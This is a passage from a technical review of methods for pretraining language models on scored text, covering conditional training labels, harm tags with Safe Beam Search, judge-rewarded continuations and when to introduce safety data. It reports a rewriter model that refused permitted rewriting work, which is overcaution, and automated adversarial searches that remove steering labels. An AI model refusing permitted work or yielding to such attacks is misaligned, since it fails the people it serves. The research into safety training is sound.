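If the baseline is estimated before the token, it is −0.45 for both "stupid" and "friendly", so AWR learns the same probabilities as RWR. If it is estimated after the token, it is −0.9 for "stupid" and 0 for "friendly". These estimates equal the rewards, so both advantages are zero and the model learns the frequencies in the training text, as it would by maximum likelihood.

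AWR's slight improvements in the 2023 experiment would fit the last row, but they don't show that the program worked this way, because setting β too high would also weaken the effect. A developer can check an implementation by printing the weights of a few insulting words. If those weights are all close to 1, the weighting has almost no effect.

### Settings for each task

| Task | α | β | Example of an unwanted segment | Its weight relative to a clean segment in the same context |
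|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.5 | 1 | A plainly toxic sentence | 0.37 |
| Personal data | 0.5 | 0.1 | A 100-character sentence with one e-mail address | 0.90 |
| Code style | 0.05 | 1 | `x,y=5,6` | 0.65 |

The last column follows from the formula if the program takes the estimate before the token, since the baseline then cancels within a context.

Because of these settings, comparing AWR with RWR doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. For personal data, β was 0.1 for AWR but 10 for RWR, so the reward counted a hundred times as much in AWR's exponent. For code, it counted ten times as much. The RWR runs may also have included an untrained baseline, since the settings of *cpsc-rwr*, an RWR run for toxicity on Hugging Face, include a value head.

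### Why the baseline has less to do in text

In the robot example, the baseline corrected weights that differed by a factor of 1,100. Toxicity rewards lie between −1 and 0, so at β = 1 the largest RWR weight is only 2.7 times the smallest. No context can dominate the others, so the baseline has little to correct.

The baseline could become useful at a much smaller β. Suppose the possible replies to an abusive message have rewards of −0.9 and −0.5. At β = 0.05, RWR gives even the milder reply a weight of about 0.00005, so the model learns almost nothing from either. With a baseline of −0.7, the milder reply has a weight of 55 and the harsher one 0.02, so AWR would teach the model the least bad response to abuse. Weights as large as 55 can make training unstable, so Peng and colleagues capped them. Korbak and colleagues used a much larger β for toxicity.

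A baseline needs an estimate of the reward that usually follows a context, but beyond the first few words, almost every context in a pretraining corpus is unique. The value head therefore has to infer the usual reward from similar contexts. If the network memorised the text, it would instead predict the exact reward of the only continuation it had seen. Every advantage would then be zero, and AWR would become maximum likelihood. A model with 124 million parameters can memorise little of 3.32 billion tokens in one pass, so this was probably a minor problem in the 2023 experiments. It could be worse for a larger model trained on repeated data.

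Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes one post-training method that avoids this difficulty. Optimal advantage regression generates several answers to each prompt before training, scores them, and computes the prompt's value from the scores. The repeated sampling supplies the repeated contexts that a corpus lacks, but doing the same throughout pretraining would require generating a vast amount of text.

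Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) train language models on existing data with Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL, which treats the whole output as one action. The output therefore has a single advantage, so its weight cannot rise halfway through a hostile answer. The equivalent in pretraining would be to fix the value estimate at the start of each sentence.

### Competition inside the network

Predicting rewards also takes up some of the network's capacity. AlphaNeural's *final-awr* page lists an AWR code run that uses the paper's α and β and keeps the value head attached to the network. This suggests that errors in the value estimate changed the shared layers as well as the head. Training a detached head would not change those layers.

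The squared-error term is probably strongest where rewards are large in magnitude. If the estimate is −0.05 and the reward is −0.9, the gradient on the estimate is 1.7 before the factor $1-\alpha$. That is similar in size to the maximum-likelihood gradient on a token's logit, which is at most 1. For a sentence with one e-mail address, the error is about 0.01 and the gradient about 0.02. The value term could therefore have disturbed the toxicity model while barely affecting the personal-data model.

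This matches AWR's GLUE results, which showed a loss only in the toxicity task, but the larger batch size in that task could also explain the loss. The value term might even have helped in one respect, because it trains the network to recognise toxic text. Comparing an attached head with a detached one at the same batch size would separate these effects.

### Evidence from offline reinforcement learning

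Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed record of actions and rewards without trying new actions, much like pretraining on scored text. Peng and colleagues tested AWR offline on records of one million steps from an already trained program. The resulting policies, or rules for choosing actions, performed as well as that program or better. AWR can therefore work on fixed data, but the test without a baseline came from experiments in which the program being trained kept collecting data.

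Later evidence is less favourable. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked whether programs perform poorly because their value estimates are inaccurate or because they use them poorly. They compared three methods of policy extraction, the step that turns value estimates into a policy, in eight simulated environments, with 15,488 runs in total.

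The first method is AWR. The second, DDPG+BC, shifts the policy's actions toward higher estimated value while keeping them close to the recorded actions. The third draws several candidate actions from an imitation model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The table shows scores on four tasks with the same value-learning method, and higher scores are better.

| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of several candidates |
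|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running robot, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. The extraction method often mattered more than the value-learning method, except in one maze task with rare rewards and long routes. Park and colleagues advise against using AWR for extraction.

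That advice does not apply directly to language models. DDPG+BC makes small changes to a continuous action, such as the force in a joint, but a language model chooses among separate words, which cannot be adjusted by small amounts. Peng and colleagues note that methods of this kind are hard to apply to discrete actions. Choosing the best of several candidates works for text, but gave mixed results in these experiments.

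Park and colleagues' reasons for AWR's weakness don't all apply equally to text. They found that strong weighting can leave only a few examples with any influence, so the network overfits them. The β values used in 2023 made the weights far too even for this to happen. They also note that AWR's weights are always positive, so training can raise the probability of every recorded action, however bad. If each state is unique and the network is flexible enough, it can memorise all the actions and imitate them as if they were unweighted. This concern applies directly to text, because almost every context is unique.

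The same study found that policies often failed in situations missing from their data, and that varied data with more mistakes could produce better policies than narrower data of higher quality. This gives some support to keeping bad text in a corpus, as AWR does, rather than filtering it out. But a robot needs examples of how to recover from unusual positions, and a language model may already have learned the equivalent from the many harmless documents that discuss or respond to abuse.

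## Alternatives that use the same scores: labels and rewarded continuations

Filtering, unlikelihood training, RWR and AWR use scores to change how strongly or in which direction a model learns from a piece of text. Conditional training, which had the best overall results in the 2023 experiment, turns the scores into labels and lets the model learn from every sentence at full strength. A newer approach scores continuations that the model writes during training and rewards the better ones. It can teach the model continuations that the training text lacks but takes far more computation.

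### How conditional training works

Before training, a program puts a "good" label in front of each segment whose reward reaches the cut-off and a "bad" label in front of every other segment. The objective is maximum likelihood on the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|})$$

where $c^i$ is the label of segment $x^i$. Each label is a single token, so the model learns to predict the labels as well as the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace the general idea back to at least 2017. CTRL, a language model from 2019, used labels for a document's source, such as its web address.

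Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a label. This slightly lowered the KL divergence from GPT-3 and hardly affected the misalignment score. They suggest that a model trained only on labelled sentences predicts ordinary text less well, because ordinary text has no labels.

To generate prose, they started each text with the "good" label and then set the probability of both labels to zero, so that the model couldn't write a "bad" label and follow it with an insult. As a result, only the first sentence had a label, whereas almost every sentence had one in training. From the second sentence on, the model had to infer from the context that the text should stay clean.

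### Learning from bad text without imitating it

Let $h$ be the text so far and $s$ a possible next segment. The probability of $s$ is a sum over the two labels:

$$p(s \mid h) = p(\text{good} \mid h)\,p(s \mid h, \text{good}) + p(\text{bad} \mid h)\,p(s \mid h, \text{bad})$$

Conditional training learns a separate distribution for each label, whereas maximum likelihood on unlabelled text learns only their mixture. Starting generation with the "good" label selects $p(s \mid h, \text{good})$.

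In the earlier example, half of the continuations of a phrase are the same insult, and the scorer flags 90% of these insults. Conditional training would cut the insult's probability from 50% to 9%, the same as loss masking, because only the missed insults have a "good" label. Unlike masking, it also uses the flagged sentences to teach grammar, vocabulary and facts.

That difference matters with the strict toxicity cut-off, because loss masking would have trained the model to predict only the 5% or so of sentences labelled "good". The "bad" label also covered a lot of harmless text, so "good" meant unusually clean text, which may be why conditional training reduced the range of words in the model's output.

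Labels can also help when every continuation of a context is equally bad, where weighting cannot because RWR's weights cancel out. Conditional training has no "good" examples for that context either, but the model may apply what it learned about the label in other contexts. It does not always do so, as with the prompts that contained lists of e-mail addresses. The researchers put the "good" label before each adversarial prompt, so in those prompts the label contradicted the text right after it.

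### The objection that the model can still produce it

Conditional training teaches the model to write insults after the "bad" label, and anyone who can set the label can ask for them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block that label, but people who download the model can use it. The method therefore protects against accidental insults much better than against deliberate misuse. It is also unsuitable for withholding dangerous knowledge, because the model still learns that knowledge from the text labeled "bad".

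Tan and colleagues suggest that controlling the ability with a label may be better than removing it altogether. For example, a developer could switch the label when a film script needs threatening dialogue.

Another weakness is that the label is part of the same text as the prompt, so a hostile prompt can counteract it. Castillo and colleagues address this in MANCELLE-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. A separate network reads the labels, and the language model can use that network's output but cannot change it. Users can mark each of the model's 844 labels for text features as present or absent.

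The researchers tested the labels by asking for a concept and then searching automatically for prompts that would remove it from the answer. MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model that received the request in its prompt. These tests covered general concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about toxicity. Attacks on the model's internal activations weakened the labels about as much as they weakened other steering methods.

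Detailed labels can take a lot of computation to produce. Labelling took 5% to 10% of the computing budget, and the share was that low only because the model trained on the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

### PaLM 2 and Safety Pretraining

In 2023, Google added toxicity labels to part of PaLM 2's pretraining data but published few details about them. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, notes that Google did not state the cut-off or the unit of text it scored, or explain the labels well enough for others to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 is therefore evidence that a large developer found labels practical, but not of how much they helped.

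*Safety Pretraining* (April 2025) combined labels with new text. It scored each web document for harm from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores. An 8-billion-parameter model then rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm or give context. The model turned documents scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into educational articles about the moral issues.

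The researchers also inserted a harm tag into unsafe text, at random positions amounting to 5% of its length. Safe text never contained the tag. Korbak and colleagues had stopped their model from writing labels, but here the model's prediction of the tag serves as a built-in harm detector. A method called Safe Beam Search uses it to choose each new token:

1. The program extends several drafts of the answer with a few likely tokens each.
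2. For every extended draft, it computes the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the drafts with the highest tag probabilities.
4. It keeps the most likely of the remaining drafts and repeats the process.

The tag fills about 5% of positions in unsafe text, so a tag probability near 5% means the model treats the text as almost certainly unsafe, and 1% corresponds to about a one-in-five chance that it is unsafe. But the search always discards half of the drafts, so if all of them are harmful, half still survive. In the version tested in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), generation stops if the model writes the tag, and the operator can show a standard refusal instead.

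The next table shows the share of harmful requests that each 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with after it was first safety-trained and then fine-tuned on harmless mathematics problems. Each row from the third on adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests | Average on nine standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
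| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus harm tags | about 8% | – |

Training only on the safest documents made the model less safe than training on everything. Sam and colleagues found the same pattern in base models: under ordinary sampling, those trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests most often. Rewriting documents and adding refusals more than offset the loss of safety, and the average test score barely changed.

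The tags reduced compliance further, from 20% to about 8%, but the 8% figure appears to include Safe Beam Search, so the tags alone may do less. A model trained with tags only in post-training complied about 30% of the time. Comparing that rate with 8% overstates the benefit of early tags, because this model had standard pretraining and so apparently also lacked the rewritten text and refusals. A better comparison for its 30% is the 38.8% for unfiltered text.

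### Rewarding what the model writes

Filtering and reweighting can only select from existing text. If every reply to a certain kind of abusive message is abusive, neither method can show the model a polite one. A second model can write a polite reply, as in *Safety Pretraining*, or the model in training can try several replies and learn from the best one.

Tan and colleagues, at Meta, combined these options in a method they call Self-Improving Pretraining. Each training step has four parts:

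1. A program splits a document into a prefix and the next 128 tokens, the suffix.
2. It collects possible continuations of the prefix. These can include the original suffix, a rewritten suffix, and samples from the model in training.
3. A judge model rates each continuation for safety and compares them in pairs for quality.
4. The program updates the model using the judge's scores.

The prefix stays unchanged even if it is toxic, so the model learns to continue toxic text with harmless text. Maximum likelihood would instead train it to continue with more toxic text.

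In the safety experiments, the rewriter and the judge were both versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The original model refused to rewrite unsafe text, so the researchers trained the rewriter further, rewarding it for copying safe suffixes exactly and for replacing unsafe ones with safe, coherent text.

They tested two kinds of update. The first is ordinary maximum likelihood on the highest-scoring continuation. This resembles RWR with a very small β, except that it chooses among several continuations of the same prefix, and a corpus almost never contains more than one. The second is DPO on the best and worst continuations, called "online" because the samples come from the current version of the model.

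### Results with a pretrained model

The team first continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter model on documents selected for unsafe content. The safety score is an average over five test sets. The quality columns show how often a judge preferred the model's continuations of harmless and unsafe prefixes to the starting model's.

| Training | Safety | Quality, harmless prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes |
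|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Maximum likelihood on original text | 75.5 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
| Maximum likelihood on rewrites | 86.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Maximum likelihood on the better of a rewrite and one sample | 85.0 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| Online DPO, original suffix and one sample | 82.5 | 55.7 | 84.7 |
| Online DPO, original suffix and 16 samples | 91.1 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Maximum likelihood on one sample, no judge | 99.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

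Rewrites alone produced about two thirds of the largest safety gain achieved without a collapse, and adding a judge to choose between a rewrite and one sample did not help. Online DPO improved safety more than rewrites did only with many samples, probably because a larger set more often contains both a safe and an unsafe continuation, which gives DPO a clear contrast to learn from.

The gain was largest on text like the training data. On held-out passages from the same collection, the share of safe continuations rose from 68.0% to 93.4%. But on a set of unsafe requests, the safety score rose only from 39.5 to 49.0, so the method did not replace training a model to refuse.

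The last row of the table is the collapse into meaningless text. It follows from the mathematics of training a model on its own samples. For a given prefix, the average gradient over all possible samples $y$ is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

On average, the model's own samples give it no direction to improve in. Each update still shifts the parameters slightly depending on the sample drawn, and the next samples come from the changed model, so errors can build up. A judge gives the updates a direction, and original or rewritten suffixes keep the model close to text from another source.

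### Results from scratch

The team also trained the same design from random parameters for 21,000 updates, with at most one sample per prefix.

| Training | Safety | Quality, harmless prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood on original text | 85.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Maximum likelihood on rewrites | 96.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Better of the original and a rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
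| Better of a rewrite and one sample | 97.5 | 32.4 | 12.1 |

Rewrites again account for most of the safety gain, and judged samples add only 0.8 points. The safety scores are hard to interpret because these models wrote very poor text. The baseline scores higher on safety than the pretrained model, which scores 76.9, yet a judge almost never preferred the baseline's writing. Some of its text was probably too incoherent to be harmful. The judged samples made a bigger difference to quality, but even the best of these models usually lost to the pretrained one.

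Early in training, the judge mostly chose original or rewritten suffixes, and it chose the model's own samples more often as they improved. A developer could therefore start with rewrites and add samples later, as Tan and colleagues suggest.

### The computing cost

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower than ordinary pretraining, especially when it samples continuations. The run with 16 samples used 64 GPUs for 2,000 updates. Generating 16 samples takes about five times as much computation as training the 1.4-billion-parameter model on one suffix by maximum likelihood. The samples and the original suffix form 136 pairs, and just processing the continuations in those pairs with an 8-billion-parameter judge takes roughly 500 times as much computation as training on the suffix, not counting the prefix, the judge's written reasoning or repeated judgements.

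Comparing each sample only with the original suffix reduces the number of comparisons from 136 to 16. In the experiment, this lowered safety only slightly, from 91.1 to 89.0, but it lowered quality after unsafe prefixes from 77.7 to 51.9, which removed most of the gain in quality.

Rewrites take much less compute than online DPO. Generating one with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about twice as much compute as training the 1.4-billion-parameter model on it, and this ratio falls as the model being trained gets larger. A developer can also prepare the rewrites in advance and reuse them for several models, whereas online DPO needs new samples and judgements for each model.

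## Using feedback throughout pretraining or only at the end

A developer can start pretraining with maximum likelihood and switch to another objective later, so that only the text after the switch needs scores. In the 2023 experiment, models that switched late wrote text that was less clean than that of models that used conditional training from the start, most clearly for toxicity and personal data. In studies from 2026 on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, starting earliest was not always best. In one of them, safety text protected a model only if it came at the very end of pretraining.

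### Switching after 50% or 90% of the tokens

Korbak and colleagues took copies of their maximum-likelihood models after 1.66 billion and 2.97 billion of the 3.32 billion training tokens, then trained them on the remaining tokens with each of the five other objectives. All the models therefore trained on the same number of tokens, but with feedback on 100%, 50% or about 10% of them.

The table shows the results for personal data. The first row is conditional training, and the other two rows appear to be the best late-start result at each point.

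| Start of feedback | Tokens with feedback | Misalignment score | Characters per detected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 |
| After 50% of the tokens | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 |
| After 90% of the tokens | About 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 |

In one passage, Korbak and colleagues give the last token budget as 3.3 billion, which is the length of the whole run. Their description of the setup gives 300 million and their main chart gives 330 million, so 3.3 billion must be a mistake. They also call feedback from the start "two to three times more effective" than switching to it at 90% of the run, but the two scores differ only by a factor of 1.8.

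The paper also reports a significant gap for toxicity, but only in a chart. For code, it states in one place that introducing feedback late never matched conditional training from the beginning, and in another that early feedback gave equal or better results on every task, so the gap was probably small.

The late-start models were also less robust to the adversarial search. On the personal-data task, a late-start model scored as badly after one round of the search as the model trained with feedback throughout did after ten. Across the tasks, conditional training from the start was always more robust than switching to it after 90% of pretraining, and usually more robust than switching after 50%.

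### Why the late starts did worse

In their forum post, Korbak and colleagues propose a "Fresh Start Hypothesis" that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it forgets bad behaviour. They cite earlier findings that language models retain much of their training data while learning new tasks, and that larger models retain more. They admit that this evidence is weak, because the training in those studies did not encourage the models to forget.

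The experiment cannot confirm the hypothesis, because the late-start models also received less feedback. The score under conditional training was still falling at the end of the full run, so a model with half as much feedback would probably score worse even if timing made no difference. A fairer test would compare an early and a late start after the same number of tokens with feedback. The researchers plotted scores throughout training but did not discuss this comparison.

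Training settings may have added to the gap for personal data. Conditional training that began at the 50% point used a peak learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128, while conditional training from the start used 0.0005 and 64. The late-start model therefore received fewer and probably smaller updates. For toxicity, both runs used the same settings, so these cannot explain the toxicity gap.

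Conditional training has another disadvantage when it starts late, because the model has never seen the "good" and "bad" labels. The researchers set each label's initial representation to the average of the model's existing token representations, plus a little random noise. Even so, the model's output became less clean and its ability fell for about the first 100 million tokens, which is 6% of the longer late stage and 30% of the shorter one.

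### Which objectives gain most from an early start

Korbak and colleagues also compared using each objective throughout pretraining with using it only at the end. Starting early tended to help more for objectives that reduced the misalignment score more in general. RWR and AWR hardly changed the output even when used throughout, so starting them early could make little difference.

The formulas suggest why. Suppose an insult follows some phrase in a share $q$ of cases, the scorer flags it every time, and a model trained by maximum likelihood has learned this share exactly. Just after the switch, the average push on the insult's logit, each time the phrase occurs, is

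$$-q \;\text{ (unlikelihood, } \alpha = 1\text{)}, \qquad -q(1-q) \;\text{ (loss masking)}, \qquad -q(1-q)(1-w) \;\text{ (RWR)}$$

where $w$ is the weight that RWR gives the insulting sentence. Filtering has the same effect as loss masking here if it removes the insults and keeps the harmless continuations.

| Share of insults after the phrase | Unlikelihood | Loss masking | RWR, β = 1 | RWR, β = 10 |
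|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| 1% | −0.0100 | −0.0099 | −0.0063 | −0.0009 |

At β = 10, RWR initially corrects the habit about a tenth as fast as loss masking. Its training target is also only a small reduction, so the timing of the switch can hardly matter. Unlikelihood training corrects a common insult twice as fast as loss masking but is barely faster for a rare one.

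In this simple model, the best-fitting probabilities don't depend on training before the switch, so early and late starts would reach the same probabilities after enough training. A real network might not reach them, because it shares its parameters across all contexts and its learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run.

### How the late stages differed from ordinary post-training

The 2023 experiment compares early and late use of the same objectives, but it does not compare early feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was already a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, but left it out because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. In the forum post, they also say that supervised fine-tuning allowed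 a closer comparison. Other teams had used the reinforcement learning method successfully, so Korbak and colleagues' weaker results may be due to their small models or their settings.

They also expected RLHF to need less feedback than their own approach to produce a usable assistant. They hoped conditional training would reduce the amount of RLHF a model needs, but they did not test this.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" used unusually long late stages of training with feedback, at 50% and 10% of the training budget, whereas the instruction-tuning work it cites used 0.2% to 1.6%. If only the amount of feedback mattered, an ordinary post-training stage would do even worse than switching to feedback after 90% of training. But post-training normally uses examples written or selected to show the desired behaviour, and a model probably learns more from each of these than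 from a scored sentence from a random web page.

Korbak argues in his thesis that developers should layer alignment methods, starting with pretraining on feedback and then adding fine-tuning and RLHF. On this view, pretraining on feedback is worthwhile if its benefit survives the later stages. The 2023 experiment could not show whether it does, because the team did not turn its models into assistants.

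### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of a longer run

Later studies test models after post-training, but none of the timing studies covers unlikelihood training, RWR or AWR. The timing studies change the training text and mostly keep maximum likelihood as the objective. Wang and colleagues tested unlikelihood training on a larger model, but they used it only for the last 4 billion tokens and did not compare this with starting earlier.

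Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on text rated safe until the researchers added rewritten harmful documents, refusals and, in some models, harm tags. They added these at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. They tested the models with ordinary sampling and with Safe Beam Search, which uses the tags to discard drafts likely to be harmful. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

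| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with an optimised adversarial ending | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

More training with the harm tag usually helped Safe Beam Search, as one would expect. The researchers conjecture that, under ordinary sampling, a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, but they did not test the mechanism.

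These results are consistent with the Fresh Start Hypothesis. Korbak and colleagues' late-start models had already learned to imitate toxic text and had to unlearn it. The delayed models here had trained only on safe text, so they had much less to unlearn. A model trained on unfiltered text before the switch would also have to unlearn toxic imitation, so waiting until 20% may not have the same advantage.

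As in the 2023 experiments, starting later meant training on fewer tokens with the intervention. But more such tokens did not always make the model safer, so their number alone cannot explain the pattern. The safety results appear only in charts, and the error bars show variation across repeated samples from a model, not across repeated pretraining runs. A small difference between starting at 20% and starting at 60% may therefore be chance.

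Starting the interventions early did not reduce general ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 37.2% with the interventions from the beginning of pretraining, 36.7% when they started 20% of the way through, 35.6% when they started at 60%, and 36.1% without them. Most of the difference between using them from the beginning and not using them comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0% respectively. The rewritten documents may have helped by preserving facts that safe-only training leaves out.

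### What the model sees last

Korbak and colleagues also ran their toxicity experiment in reverse, with conditional training for the first half and maximum likelihood for the second. They published the result only as a curve, without discussing it. In theory, the model should start producing insults again in the second half, at least when it generates text without a label.

In a larger experiment on the order of training data, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026, *Similar Models Learn Differently*) found that later text can largely cancel the effect of earlier safety text. They started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each of several copies on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One source was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers. All the copies then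 went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on general preference data.

After instruction tuning, the copy trained on safety text and the copy trained on ordinary web text scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. DPO then made both refuse fewer harmful requests, but the refusal rate fell less for the safety copy. In a separate test of order, two more copies were trained on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO.

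| Set of harmful requests | Web text only | Safety text only | Safety text, then web text | Web text, then safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe part | 51.9 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 34.8 |

The first two columns of results exclude test requests that overlap with the safety text, but the last two may not, so comparisons are most reliable within each pair of columns. When web text came last, the model refused requests on AdvBench and XSTest about as rarely as if it had never seen the safety text.

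The effect also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning. They taught both copies to find greatest common divisors, and each reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell 16.9 points while the safety copy's fell 6.1. Pythia, a second model of similar size, showed the same pattern under DPO, with drops of 25.3 and 10.5 points, although its two copies started from different refusal rates. The researchers repeated the later stages three times but apparently not the final 500 million tokens, so part of the difference between sources could be chance.

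*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar delayed effect with text about music. Models that had seen some of this text during pretraining did no better on it right after post-training than models that had not, but they often retained more after further fine-tuning on other data. The benefit can also appear immediately, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the models still differed after identical fine-tuning and DPO.

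The protection in Lu and colleagues' experiment depended on how large the final stage was relative to the training before it. When 500 million tokens of safety text followed 49 billion tokens of earlier training, a ratio of about 1%, refusal fell 9.1 points less in the safety copy than in the web copy. After 504 billion tokens, the difference was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so it could be chance. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. If protection depends on keeping that 1% ratio, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text at the end.

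Even with only 1% safety text, the safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and its average on four tests of general ability was about 0.9 points lower. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The final stage therefore preserved a general tendency to refuse, but the evidence that it made the answers safer is weak.
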